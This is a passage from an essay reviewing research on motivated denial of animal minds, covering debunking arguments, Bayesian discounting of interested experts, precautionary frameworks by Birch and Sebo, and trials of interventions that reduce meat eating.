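| Measure beliefs before and after the use ends | Estimates rise afterwards without new evidence | Estimates stay the same, or rise first and lead people to stop | People who stop may want to justify stopping |

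The experiment in which students expected to taste lamb or an apple is the best existing example of changing the stake. Little and Nunnari varied whether people learned their stake before or after the evidence, which can also show whether the stake affects how they read it. The order would make no difference to a perfectly rational person's final belief, so if the two groups end up believing different things, the stake has probably changed how they read the evidence.

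The experiments used real American ballot proposals that had supporters and opponents in both parties. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's politicians backed a proposal either before or after reading reasons for or against it. Support from their own party moved participants more than twice as much as a good reason did. But the order made no difference, so party loyalty did not seem to distort how they read the reasons.

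The second experiment left out the parties and assigned participants to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the evidence, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent. Their beliefs began to drift towards the assigned side as they read, and this accounted for about half of the difference between the two gaps. However, participants did not remember the evidence for their own side significantly better.

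Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may therefore reason with more bias than ordinary voters. If the same is true of beliefs about animals, a spokesman for the fishing industry or a campaigner for hens will interpret the evidence with more bias than a shopper. Leach and colleagues came close to testing this in a memory experiment that varied when people learned that an invented animal was a pet or food. The timing made no difference, but no participant was going to eat the animal or had to defend anyone who did.

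Researchers have mostly used vegetarians as the group with nothing at stake, but vegetarians may want to think highly of animals. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) instead told 117 British participants that pigs were either cleverer or less clever than dogs. Some participants then rated how guilty they felt about eating pigs and how wrong it was. Others answered for "John", an imaginary dog owner who loves bacon and had just learned the same thing. On a 0 to 100 scale, the news that pigs were clever raised the concern participants expected of John from 29 to 60, but raised participants' own concern only from 33 to 43.

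Everyone judged the same animal on the same facts, so different beliefs about different species cannot explain the result. But participants may have expected John to be moved because people in stories usually are. Also, the result is about moral concern, and participants accepted what they read about pigs' intelligence.

It is still better evidence than Piazza and Loughnan's comparison of pigs with tapirs. In that experiment, learning that an animal was intelligent raised concern by 9 points for pigs, 16 for tapirs and 23 for an invented species. The increase was significant for tapirs and the invented species but not for pigs. However, the three increases did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.32), so the experiment doesn't show that people treat evidence about pigs differently.

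Comparing how much proof of pain people demand for two species works best if the species are alike. A researcher could describe an experiment in which injured fish stop feeding until they receive morphine, telling half the participants that the fish were trout and half that they were sticklebacks, which hardly anyone eats. The researcher would then ask how strongly the experiment suggests that the fish feel pain. Few people have reason to think that trout feel less than sticklebacks, so a stricter standard for trout would be difficult to defend.

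We can make a similar comparison within one sceptic's work. The strict sceptics whom Birch respects can still privately believe that their dogs are conscious, because they apply their rules about evidence only to science. But a scientist who enforces those rules in papers about trout and relaxes them in papers about dogs needs a reason for the difference. Some reasons are good, such as a difference between the two animals' brains, but others may have more to do with who funds his laboratory.

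The fourth test is whether the belief changes when the use ends. Suppose a woman attributes more feeling to cattle after she gives up beef, though she has learned nothing new about them. Eating beef was probably holding her estimate down. But if her estimate rose first, she may have given up beef because of it. People who choose to stop are poor subjects for this test because something has often just persuaded them to. People forced to stop by illness are better subjects. For example, bites from certain ticks can make people allergic to red meat, and a researcher could follow such patients for several years. An unchanged estimate would not rule out motive, though, because a belief can outlast the interest that produced it, as some claims about Black people's bodies outlasted slavery.

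### Whether an interested origin counts against a belief

Suppose all four tests show that a trout farmer's doubts about fish pain come from his income. Concluding from this that fish feel pain would be what philosophers call the *genetic fallacy*, which means treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true.

A *debunking argument* makes a more modest claim, about whether the believer has good grounds. Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, sets out its usual form:

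1. Some process explains why we hold a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. Therefore the belief is unjustified.

He illustrates it with a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that her belief came from the pill should suspend judgement, unless she has independent reasons for the belief. Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, so a debunking argument can undermine a true belief, and it does so without giving any support to the opposite belief.

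Jaquet's own target is the moral belief that human interests matter much more than the similar interests of animals. He and Florian Cova ran three online studies in which some meat-eaters read about the ethical arguments against meat or the suffering of livestock, while others read about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet or about growing grain. The first group agreed more, for example, that human interests should always take priority. Jaquet concludes that people hold this belief largely because it relieves the discomfort of eating meat.

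Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, reply that people may already believe that humans matter more, and that the discomfort only strengthens the belief. The studies are equally consistent with this, since participants who had read nothing about animal suffering also tended to put humans first. Jaquet, who anticipated the objection, answers that those participants also ate meat, so they probably felt some discomfort all the time. He adds that the 81 vegetarians in the studies mostly disagreed with the statements. But people who think animals matter as much as humans are more likely to become vegetarians.

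Jaquet also argues, as a fallback, that a distorting influence weakens a belief's justification even if it is not the belief's main cause. That seems right, but then the size of the influence matters. Reading about slaughter lowered meat-eaters' ratings of an animal's mind so little that correcting for a bias of that size would barely change a person's estimate. If decades of eating meat have lowered a person's estimate by much more, she should make a much larger correction, but nobody has measured the long-term effect.

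The discomfort might even lead to better thinking. An uneasy smoker may reflect on his habit and correctly notice that it helps him make friends. Jaquet accepts that uneasy meat-eaters might also reason their way to a sound conclusion. But he thinks the less flattering explanation remains plausible enough to cast doubt on their belief until someone shows that they do.

He goes on to argue that we should accept the opposite moral view. Most people also believe that merely biological differences, such as skin colour, don't affect how much someone matters. This conflicts with putting humans first, so once the belief in human priority loses its support, only the rival belief remains. If the argument works, it is because the rival belief already had support of its own. The argument doesn't transfer directly to pain. The experiments on trout may provide considerable evidence about whether they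 feel pain, but a farmer who gives up an unjustified belief that trout feel nothing doesn't add to that evidence.

### What an interested expert's word is worth

Most people rely on experts for their views about animal pain, and some of those experts benefit from a particular answer. We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount what the interested experts say.

Start at 50 per cent that an animal feels pain. Suppose that an expert with nothing to gain would deny it with a probability of 0.8 if the animal feels no pain and 0.2 if it does. Her denial is four times as likely if the animal feels nothing, so it should lower the estimate to 20 per cent:

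(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Now suppose another expert works for a company that farms the animal. The probability that he would deny it feels pain is 0.95 if it does not and 0.76 if it does. His denial is only 1.25 times as likely if the animal feels no pain, so it should lower the estimate only to about 44 per cent.

The same calculation gives the effect of an expert affirming pain. It also applies to a campaigner whose bias is equal and opposite to the company expert's, who affirms pain with a probability of 0.95 if the animal feels it and 0.76 if it does not.

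| Who speaks | Estimate after a denial | Estimate after an affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with nothing to gain | 20% | 80% |
| Expert who gains from denying pain | 44% | 83% |
| Expert who gains from affirming pain | 17% | 56% |

The company expert's denial is weak evidence that the animal feels nothing. It would be evidence that the animal feels pain only if he were more likely to deny pain when it is real than when it is not. This could happen if companies hired experts to deny pain only when the evidence for it had begun to worry customers. But then people could learn more from that evidence than from the denial.

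An admission that goes against the speaker's interest is more persuasive than the same claim from an outsider. For example, the people connected with the British fishing industry who said they believed fish feel pain are more persuasive than campaigners who say so.

If six company experts each reached the same denial independently, the estimate would fall to about 21 per cent, almost as low as it would after a denial from one expert with nothing to gain. But six employees of one firm are not independent, so the last five denials may add no evidence.

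An expert's interest in a conclusion is a reason to discount his word, but not arguments and data that other people can check. The claim that fish lack the brain structures needed for pain is just as sound or unsound whoever makes it. Interest can still affect which experiments an expert runs and which results he publishes, so an outsider should also ask what evidence is missing.

People who gain from affirming minds need the same scrutiny. The text about clever pigs that Piazza and Loughnan gave their participants came from the website of the Humane Society, an animal-welfare charity. It may be accurate, but the charity had a reason to choose the pigs' most impressive feats. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that people might design or select AI systems for their skill at attracting worship, dedication or romantic attachment. A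 user's belief that such a system loves her would be poor evidence that it feels anything, because the system would be good at producing that belief whether or not it felt anything.

### Acting while the doubt remains

People have to decide how to treat animals before anyone settles what the animals feel. Giving less weight to denials from experts with something to gain changes some of these decisions but not others. Suppose an operation would do 10 units of harm to a fish if fish feel pain, and none if they don't. Suppose also that, after an expert denies that fish feel pain, the probability that they do is 20 per cent if the expert had nothing to gain and 44 per cent if the expert did. The expected harm is 2 units in the first case and 4.4 in the second. A painkiller with a burden of 1 unit is worth giving in both cases. The expert's interest affects the choice only when the burden of a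 precaution is between 2 and 4.4 units.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch proposes a way to act without agreement on who can feel. He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if people understand the being well enough to design precautions. Birch argues that it is reckless or negligent to put such a being at risk of suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Insect larvae and spiders do not yet qualify and need more research. He wants informed and democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels, to decide which precautions are proportionate.

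This leaves a company with much less to gain by insisting on proof. A crab processor can go on doubting that crabs feel pain, and may be right, but he still has to ask whether he could kill them more gently at a reasonable cost. Birch has had some success with this approach. His 2021 review of the evidence on octopuses and crabs appears to have changed British policy.

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Jeff Sebo argues more broadly that we should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering, which he thinks includes insects and perhaps present or near-future AI systems. He describes two ways to do this without choosing between them. On the *expected weight view*, we multiply the harm a being might suffer by the probability that it can suffer it, as in the fish example. On the *precautionary view*, we assume that a harm will happen if it might.

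Precaution is easy to confuse with ordinary weighing of expected harm. Accepting a loss of 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is simple arithmetic, since the expected loss is 10 units. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that precaution becomes a separate principle only when it requires people to give up more than the expected loss, for example 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500. Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors wrongly thought she was unconscious and kept her on a breathing tube for months without sedation. Her case is a strong argument for sedating such patients, but the argument doesn't need a separate principle of precaution, because the burden of sedation is small and the possible suffering was immense.

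Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also object that appealing to precaution does not settle which mistake to avoid. Someone who mainly wants to spare fish will restrict fishing on suggestive evidence of pain, while someone who mainly wants to protect fishermen's livelihoods will wait for strong evidence. Birch answers that people who deny feeling to beings that have it tend to do them terrible harm, while treating a thing without feelings as if it had them usually does less harm. His critics reply that this depends on facts nobody knows yet. Even if ants can feel, it isn't obvious that losing a colony of ten million would be worse than the death of a neighbour.

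Very small probabilities are a problem for Sebo, because microbes are so numerous that even a tiny chance that they feel could outweigh every human interest. He says he should not devote his life to looking after the microbes in his body, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find his basis for this unclear. Yet if he sets a cut-off probability, people will disagree about where to put it, and a farmer or a pharmaceutical company will have an obvious preference.

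The same difficulty arises in Birch's citizens' panels. Most members would presumably eat meat, and they would be deciding which precautions are proportionate for the animals they eat. A member who fully accepts that chickens suffer could still protect his interest in eating them by exaggerating what better conditions would cost. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect such panels to favour tradition and established human interests. Birch would allow panels to include representatives for animals but does not require it. His critics calculate what a panel might look like if each species were represented according to its numbers, its likelihood of feeling and how much it could feel. If insects had a 10 per cent chance of feeling a millionth as much as humans do, they would have about a hundred representatives for every one that humans had.

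Of the two critics, one is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather change the principles that lead to that conclusion. Changing the principles suits human beings better, which is a reason to examine the arguments for it closely but doesn't show that they are wrong.

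## What weakens motivated denial

People deny an animal's mind so that they can go on eating it only if they have something to gain, some concern for the animal, and enough doubt about what it feels to accept a comfortable answer. Campaigners mostly try to remove the doubt by telling people what farm animals go through. Researchers have tested such appeals many times, but usually measured what people ate or planned to eat and seldom what they believed about animals.

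### Telling people about the victim

*Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) pooled 100 studies with 24,817 participants. The appeals included leaflets, mock newspaper articles, photographs and videos, and most took less than five minutes. Seeing an appeal raised a person's chance of being counted as eating little meat by 22 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 33). If 50 in every 100 people who saw no appeal counted as eating little meat, about 61 in every 100 who saw one would.

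Most of those people had only said that they ate little meat or planned to. Fifty-seven of the studies measured intentions, 41 used people's reports of what they had eaten, and only two measured consumption directly. In about half of the studies, people answered questions straight after the appeal. When Mathur and colleagues left out the studies of intentions, the effect halved to 11 per cent and was no longer significant. They calculate that a wish to please the researcher could explain the whole result only if it raised the chance of reporting low consumption by 22 per cent. A bias of that size seems plausible when people have just read an appeal.

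Animal charities ran many of the studies, and one of the reviewers worked for a charity's research group. Their stake in the outcome doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since the unpublished studies, which included the charities' reports, found smaller effects than the published ones.

A later, stricter review was less encouraging. Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, included only randomised trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began, and found 41 with about 87,000 participants. Across all interventions, consumption fell by 0.07 standard deviations. Appeals to animal welfare reduced it by 0.03, less than appeals to health (0.08) or the environment (0.09). After correction for publication bias, the overall effect was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero.

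These reviews offer only indirect evidence about denial. In about two thirds of the 100 studies, the appeal described an animal's inner states, and these appeals had no larger effects than the rest (a ratio of 1.00, interval 0.74 to 1.33). If people kept eating meat because they doubted that animals have minds, the descriptions should have made the appeals more effective. Either readers resisted the descriptions, or they believed them and ate as before. Piazza and Loughnan's participants accepted that pigs are clever but were little more troubled about eating them, which makes the second explanation more likely. However, the interval is wide, and the studies that described minds may have differed from the others in other ways.

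It may also matter which part of the mind people hear about. In the memory experiments, remembering more evidence of animals' abilities did not make participants more concerned about eating them. According to *Beyond the Choice of What You Put in Your Mouth*, a review of research on veganism, Leach and colleagues found in other work that information about animals' pain, nostalgia or empathy affected moral beliefs about harming them. This fits the survey by Gray and colleagues, which linked distress at harming a being mainly to its perceived capacity for experience.

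### Arguing about what follows from suffering

Some people accept that pigs suffer but think no more about it. Further evidence of suffering gives them little reason to change, but an argument about what that suffering means for their own meals might. James Rachels's essay *The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism* assumes that factory-farmed animals suffer greatly and argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify their suffering.

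In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) had about half the students in four large Californian classes read the essay and discuss it for fifty minutes, while the other half discussed giving to charity. They then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students. Singer is a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, but Schwitzgebel had predicted that the class would not detectably change purchases. He had earlier found that philosophy professors condemned eating meat more than other professors did but ate about as much of it.

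The same researchers, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, ran a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), with purchase records for 113 students who read the essay and 226 who were not in the classes. They also describe a similar study by Jalil and colleagues, who taught economics students about meat's effects on the climate and health. The table gives the percentage of purchases that contained meat. The philosophy rows leave out purchases under $4.99, which were mostly snacks and drinks.

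| Students | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, 2017 | 52 | 45 | 52 before and after |
| Philosophy, 2019 | 51 | 42 | No change |
| Economics (Jalil and colleagues) | 58 | 54 | 65 to 67 throughout |

These are real purchases, so they are better evidence than intentions. But in 2017 only vegetarians taught the classes on meat, and some students may have replaced a meal with snacks. The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for one campus restaurant, and 10 per cent of those who used them bought a meal without meat, whichever topic they had discussed. The economics students had roughly returned to their old habits by the end of the year.

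Schwitzgebel and colleagues showed half of the 2019 students a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from about 36 per cent at the start of term to 51 per cent among students who saw the film and 56 per cent among those who only read and discussed the essay. The film therefore added nothing to the change in opinion, although it may have added to the change in purchases.

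The questionnaires did not cover what animals can feel, so the students may have changed their view of pigs or only their view of eating pork. There is reason to suspect the latter, because students in the economics class bought less meat after hearing about meat's effects on the climate and their own health.

### Lowering the stake

The theory predicts that people who give up an animal product will come to attribute more mind to the animal, because they no longer have an interest in denying it. Vegetarians do attribute more mind to animals than meat-eaters do, but this difference alone cannot show whether the diet or the belief came first. *Minding some animals but not others* offers a more revealing comparison, among 558 people with five different diets. Pescatarians, who eat fish but not meat, attributed less mind to aquatic animals, relative to farmed land animals, than the other groups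 did. Pescatarians and vegetarians also attributed less mind to dairy cows than to beef cows, and less to laying hens than to chickens raised for meat. Meat-eaters and vegans did not make these distinctions.

Someone who already thought that fish feel little might choose to keep eating fish. It is much less plausible that vegetarians first decided that dairy cows have simpler minds than beef cows and then chose a diet to match. They seem to have formed the belief because they still consumed dairy. Perhaps the word "beef" made some vegetarians picture a frightened animal at the abattoir, but vegans have the same associations and did not rate dairy cows' minds lower.

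Researchers have to follow people who stop eating meat to see their beliefs change. In *Monitoring a meat-free pledge with smartphones*, Piazza, Gregson and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned groups of people in Britain, Germany and Australia to try 28 days without meat or to eat as usual. The 325 participants in the analysis reported their meals by phone every day and sent photographs of the main one. Those who had pledged ate less meat during the month, but a month later they were eating as much as before.

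The pledge did not change how strongly participants agreed that eating meat is necessary, normal, natural and nice. Agreement had fallen slightly in both groups by the last survey, perhaps because the researchers had sent everyone the same list of reasons to eat less meat. Piazza and colleagues had also planned to ask about the treatment of farmed animals but left the questions out by mistake.

A month without meat may be a poor test of the theory. The pledgers craved meat more than the other participants did, and most presumably expected to eat it again, so they still had a reason to play down the animals' minds. They also had years of eating meat to justify.

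*The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* followed 40 people taking part in Veganuary, a campaign to eat vegan food for January, and found that those who cut down most on meat became more disgusted by it. In a summary by Veganuary (2024), which has an interest in the result, the researcher Natalia Lawrence suggests that people who stop eating meat may no longer need to suppress their bad feelings about it. This is close to what the theory predicts, but disgust at meat is not a belief about animals' minds, and the study had no comparison group.

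Better substitutes or higher meat prices would reduce people's stake in eating meat without relying on willpower. Macdonald and Vivalt's experiment on substitutes gave mixed results. Green and colleagues found no trial of price changes that met their standards, even with consumption as the outcome. A price trial would be the most direct test of motivated denial and would also fill this gap in research on diet.

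### Rewarding accuracy

If wanting a particular answer distorts people's beliefs, wanting the right answer more strongly should reduce the distortion. Having to justify a conclusion can help, but in Tetlock's simulated trial it helped only people who knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. If a minister asks fish farmers to defend their view of fish pain after they have published it, the farmers may offer better excuses for it instead of reconsidering it.

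Researchers can pay people for accuracy only when there is a correct answer to check against, and nobody can score the statement that trout feel pain as right or wrong. The updating task has correct answers, so a researcher could pay half the meat-eaters for getting close to them. Payment might also remove bias caused by carelessness, so the study should include vegetarians, who showed nearly the same bias, and pay half of them too. A wish to go on eating pork would be the better explanation only if payment improved the meat-eaters' answers more than the vegetarians'.

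Some people who use animals lose money when they misjudge what the animals feel. A dairy farmer who fails to notice that a cow is lame loses milk. He therefore has a financial reason to judge her pain accurately as far as it affects her yield, but no such reason to judge accurately whether she is bored or grieving for a calf.

### Out-groups

With human groups, the remedy depends on which belief is wrong. Telling people that the poor are fully human would probably do little about the belief that hardship has toughened them, which Cheek found to be separate from dehumanisation. Evidence of how chronic stress affects people addresses that mistake directly. Asking homeless people what they want can correct mistaken beliefs about their preferences.

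Stories about individuals can reduce open dehumanisation, as Landry and colleagues found with Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or regretted the invasion of Ukraine. But their participants had judged the soldiers as enemies and gained nothing from their pain. The result is therefore encouraging for cases of hostility, but it is little evidence that stories would sway an employer who benefits from believing that his cleaners don't get tired.

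Contact is another common proposal. The comparison by Cortes and colleagues does not support it, although they did not arrange any meetings. An overseer saw enslaved people every day but also profited from them, so a trial of contact would need to separate the effect of meeting people from the effect of profiting by them. Green and colleagues list extended contact with farm animals among the ideas that no trial meeting their standards has evaluated.

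### When guilt backfires

Appeals that make people feel guilty may lead them to deny animals' minds more strongly, particularly if they would find it hard to eat less meat. *Consumers' Attitudes towards Animal Suffering*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which Belgian participants watched a 360-degree virtual reality film of pigs dying in a slaughterhouse. They felt more concern for the animals and intended to eat fewer animal products, but the film also evoked speciesist attitudes. Guilt seems able to make people want to change their diet while also leading them to excuse it.

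On average the first effect appears to be stronger. Mathur and colleagues estimate that about 17 per cent of the appeals they reviewed had effects in the wrong direction, and that only 4 per cent had wrong-direction effects that were more than small. A minority of committed meat-eaters can still react badly, even if the average effect is good. Wang and Basso (2019), in *Animals are friends, not food*, found that presenting animals as more like humans made attitudes to eating meat less favourable because people expected to feel guilty.

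If the economic model of the meat paradox is right, giving people an easy way to act on their guilt should weaken denial, because changing what they eat would then take less effort than changing what they believe. Appeals that included a specific plant-based meal or recipe had effects about 24 per cent larger than those that did not, but this is only weak support because the estimate is so imprecise (interval from 15 per cent smaller to 80 per cent larger).

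The easy way out may also shift the harm to other animals. The same systematic review reports a trial of an animal-advocacy pamphlet in which male students ate less meat while female students switched from beef to poultry and fish. This looks like the trial in *Changing Hearts and Plates*, which tested pamphlets using data on more than 200,000 dining-hall purchases. A chicken provides far less meat than a cow, so the switch kills more animals, and people generally find it easier to believe that fish feel little.

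### Deciding before anyone depends on the answer

It may be easier to prevent a motivated belief than to remove one. In *We waited too long to take animal sentience seriously*, Leenaert argues that people who depend on a being will read unclear evidence about its mind in whatever way suits them. He calls this the "dependency bias trap". He imagines explorers finding an edible creature on a nearby planet, something between a pig and a cow. People could think clearly about whether to farm it, because nobody would be eating it yet and almost nobody would lose anything from a ban.

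His real example is Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo whom campaigners asked the courts to recognise as a legal person. Some judges were sympathetic, but Happy lost, partly because the consequences of granting personhood to such an animal seemed too great. On this account, the court was worried about the effects on society and could have reached the same decision while accepting that Happy thinks and feels. Dependence can therefore block protection even without mind denial.

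Deciding early would not remove all bias. The Americans who thought less of a tree kangaroo's suffering after reading about cooking did not depend on the animal. Investors in a new kind of farm have money at stake before the public acquires a taste for the product. Leenaert extends his argument to artificial intelligence and wants at least some people to work on its moral status now, though he accepts that they might end up protecting systems that feel nothing. Companies and users already have reasons to want one answer or the other, so this question is harder to judge impartially than the one about his imaginary planet.

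People also know least about a being before they use it. Trout farming was already an established business when Sneddon and her colleagues ran their experiments. Before licensing farms for a new species, a government could announce which findings would require farmers to use painkillers, for example that injured animals stop feeding until they receive morphine. Companies would still lobby over the choice of test, but without knowing the result, and they could not ask for stronger proof after an unwelcome one.
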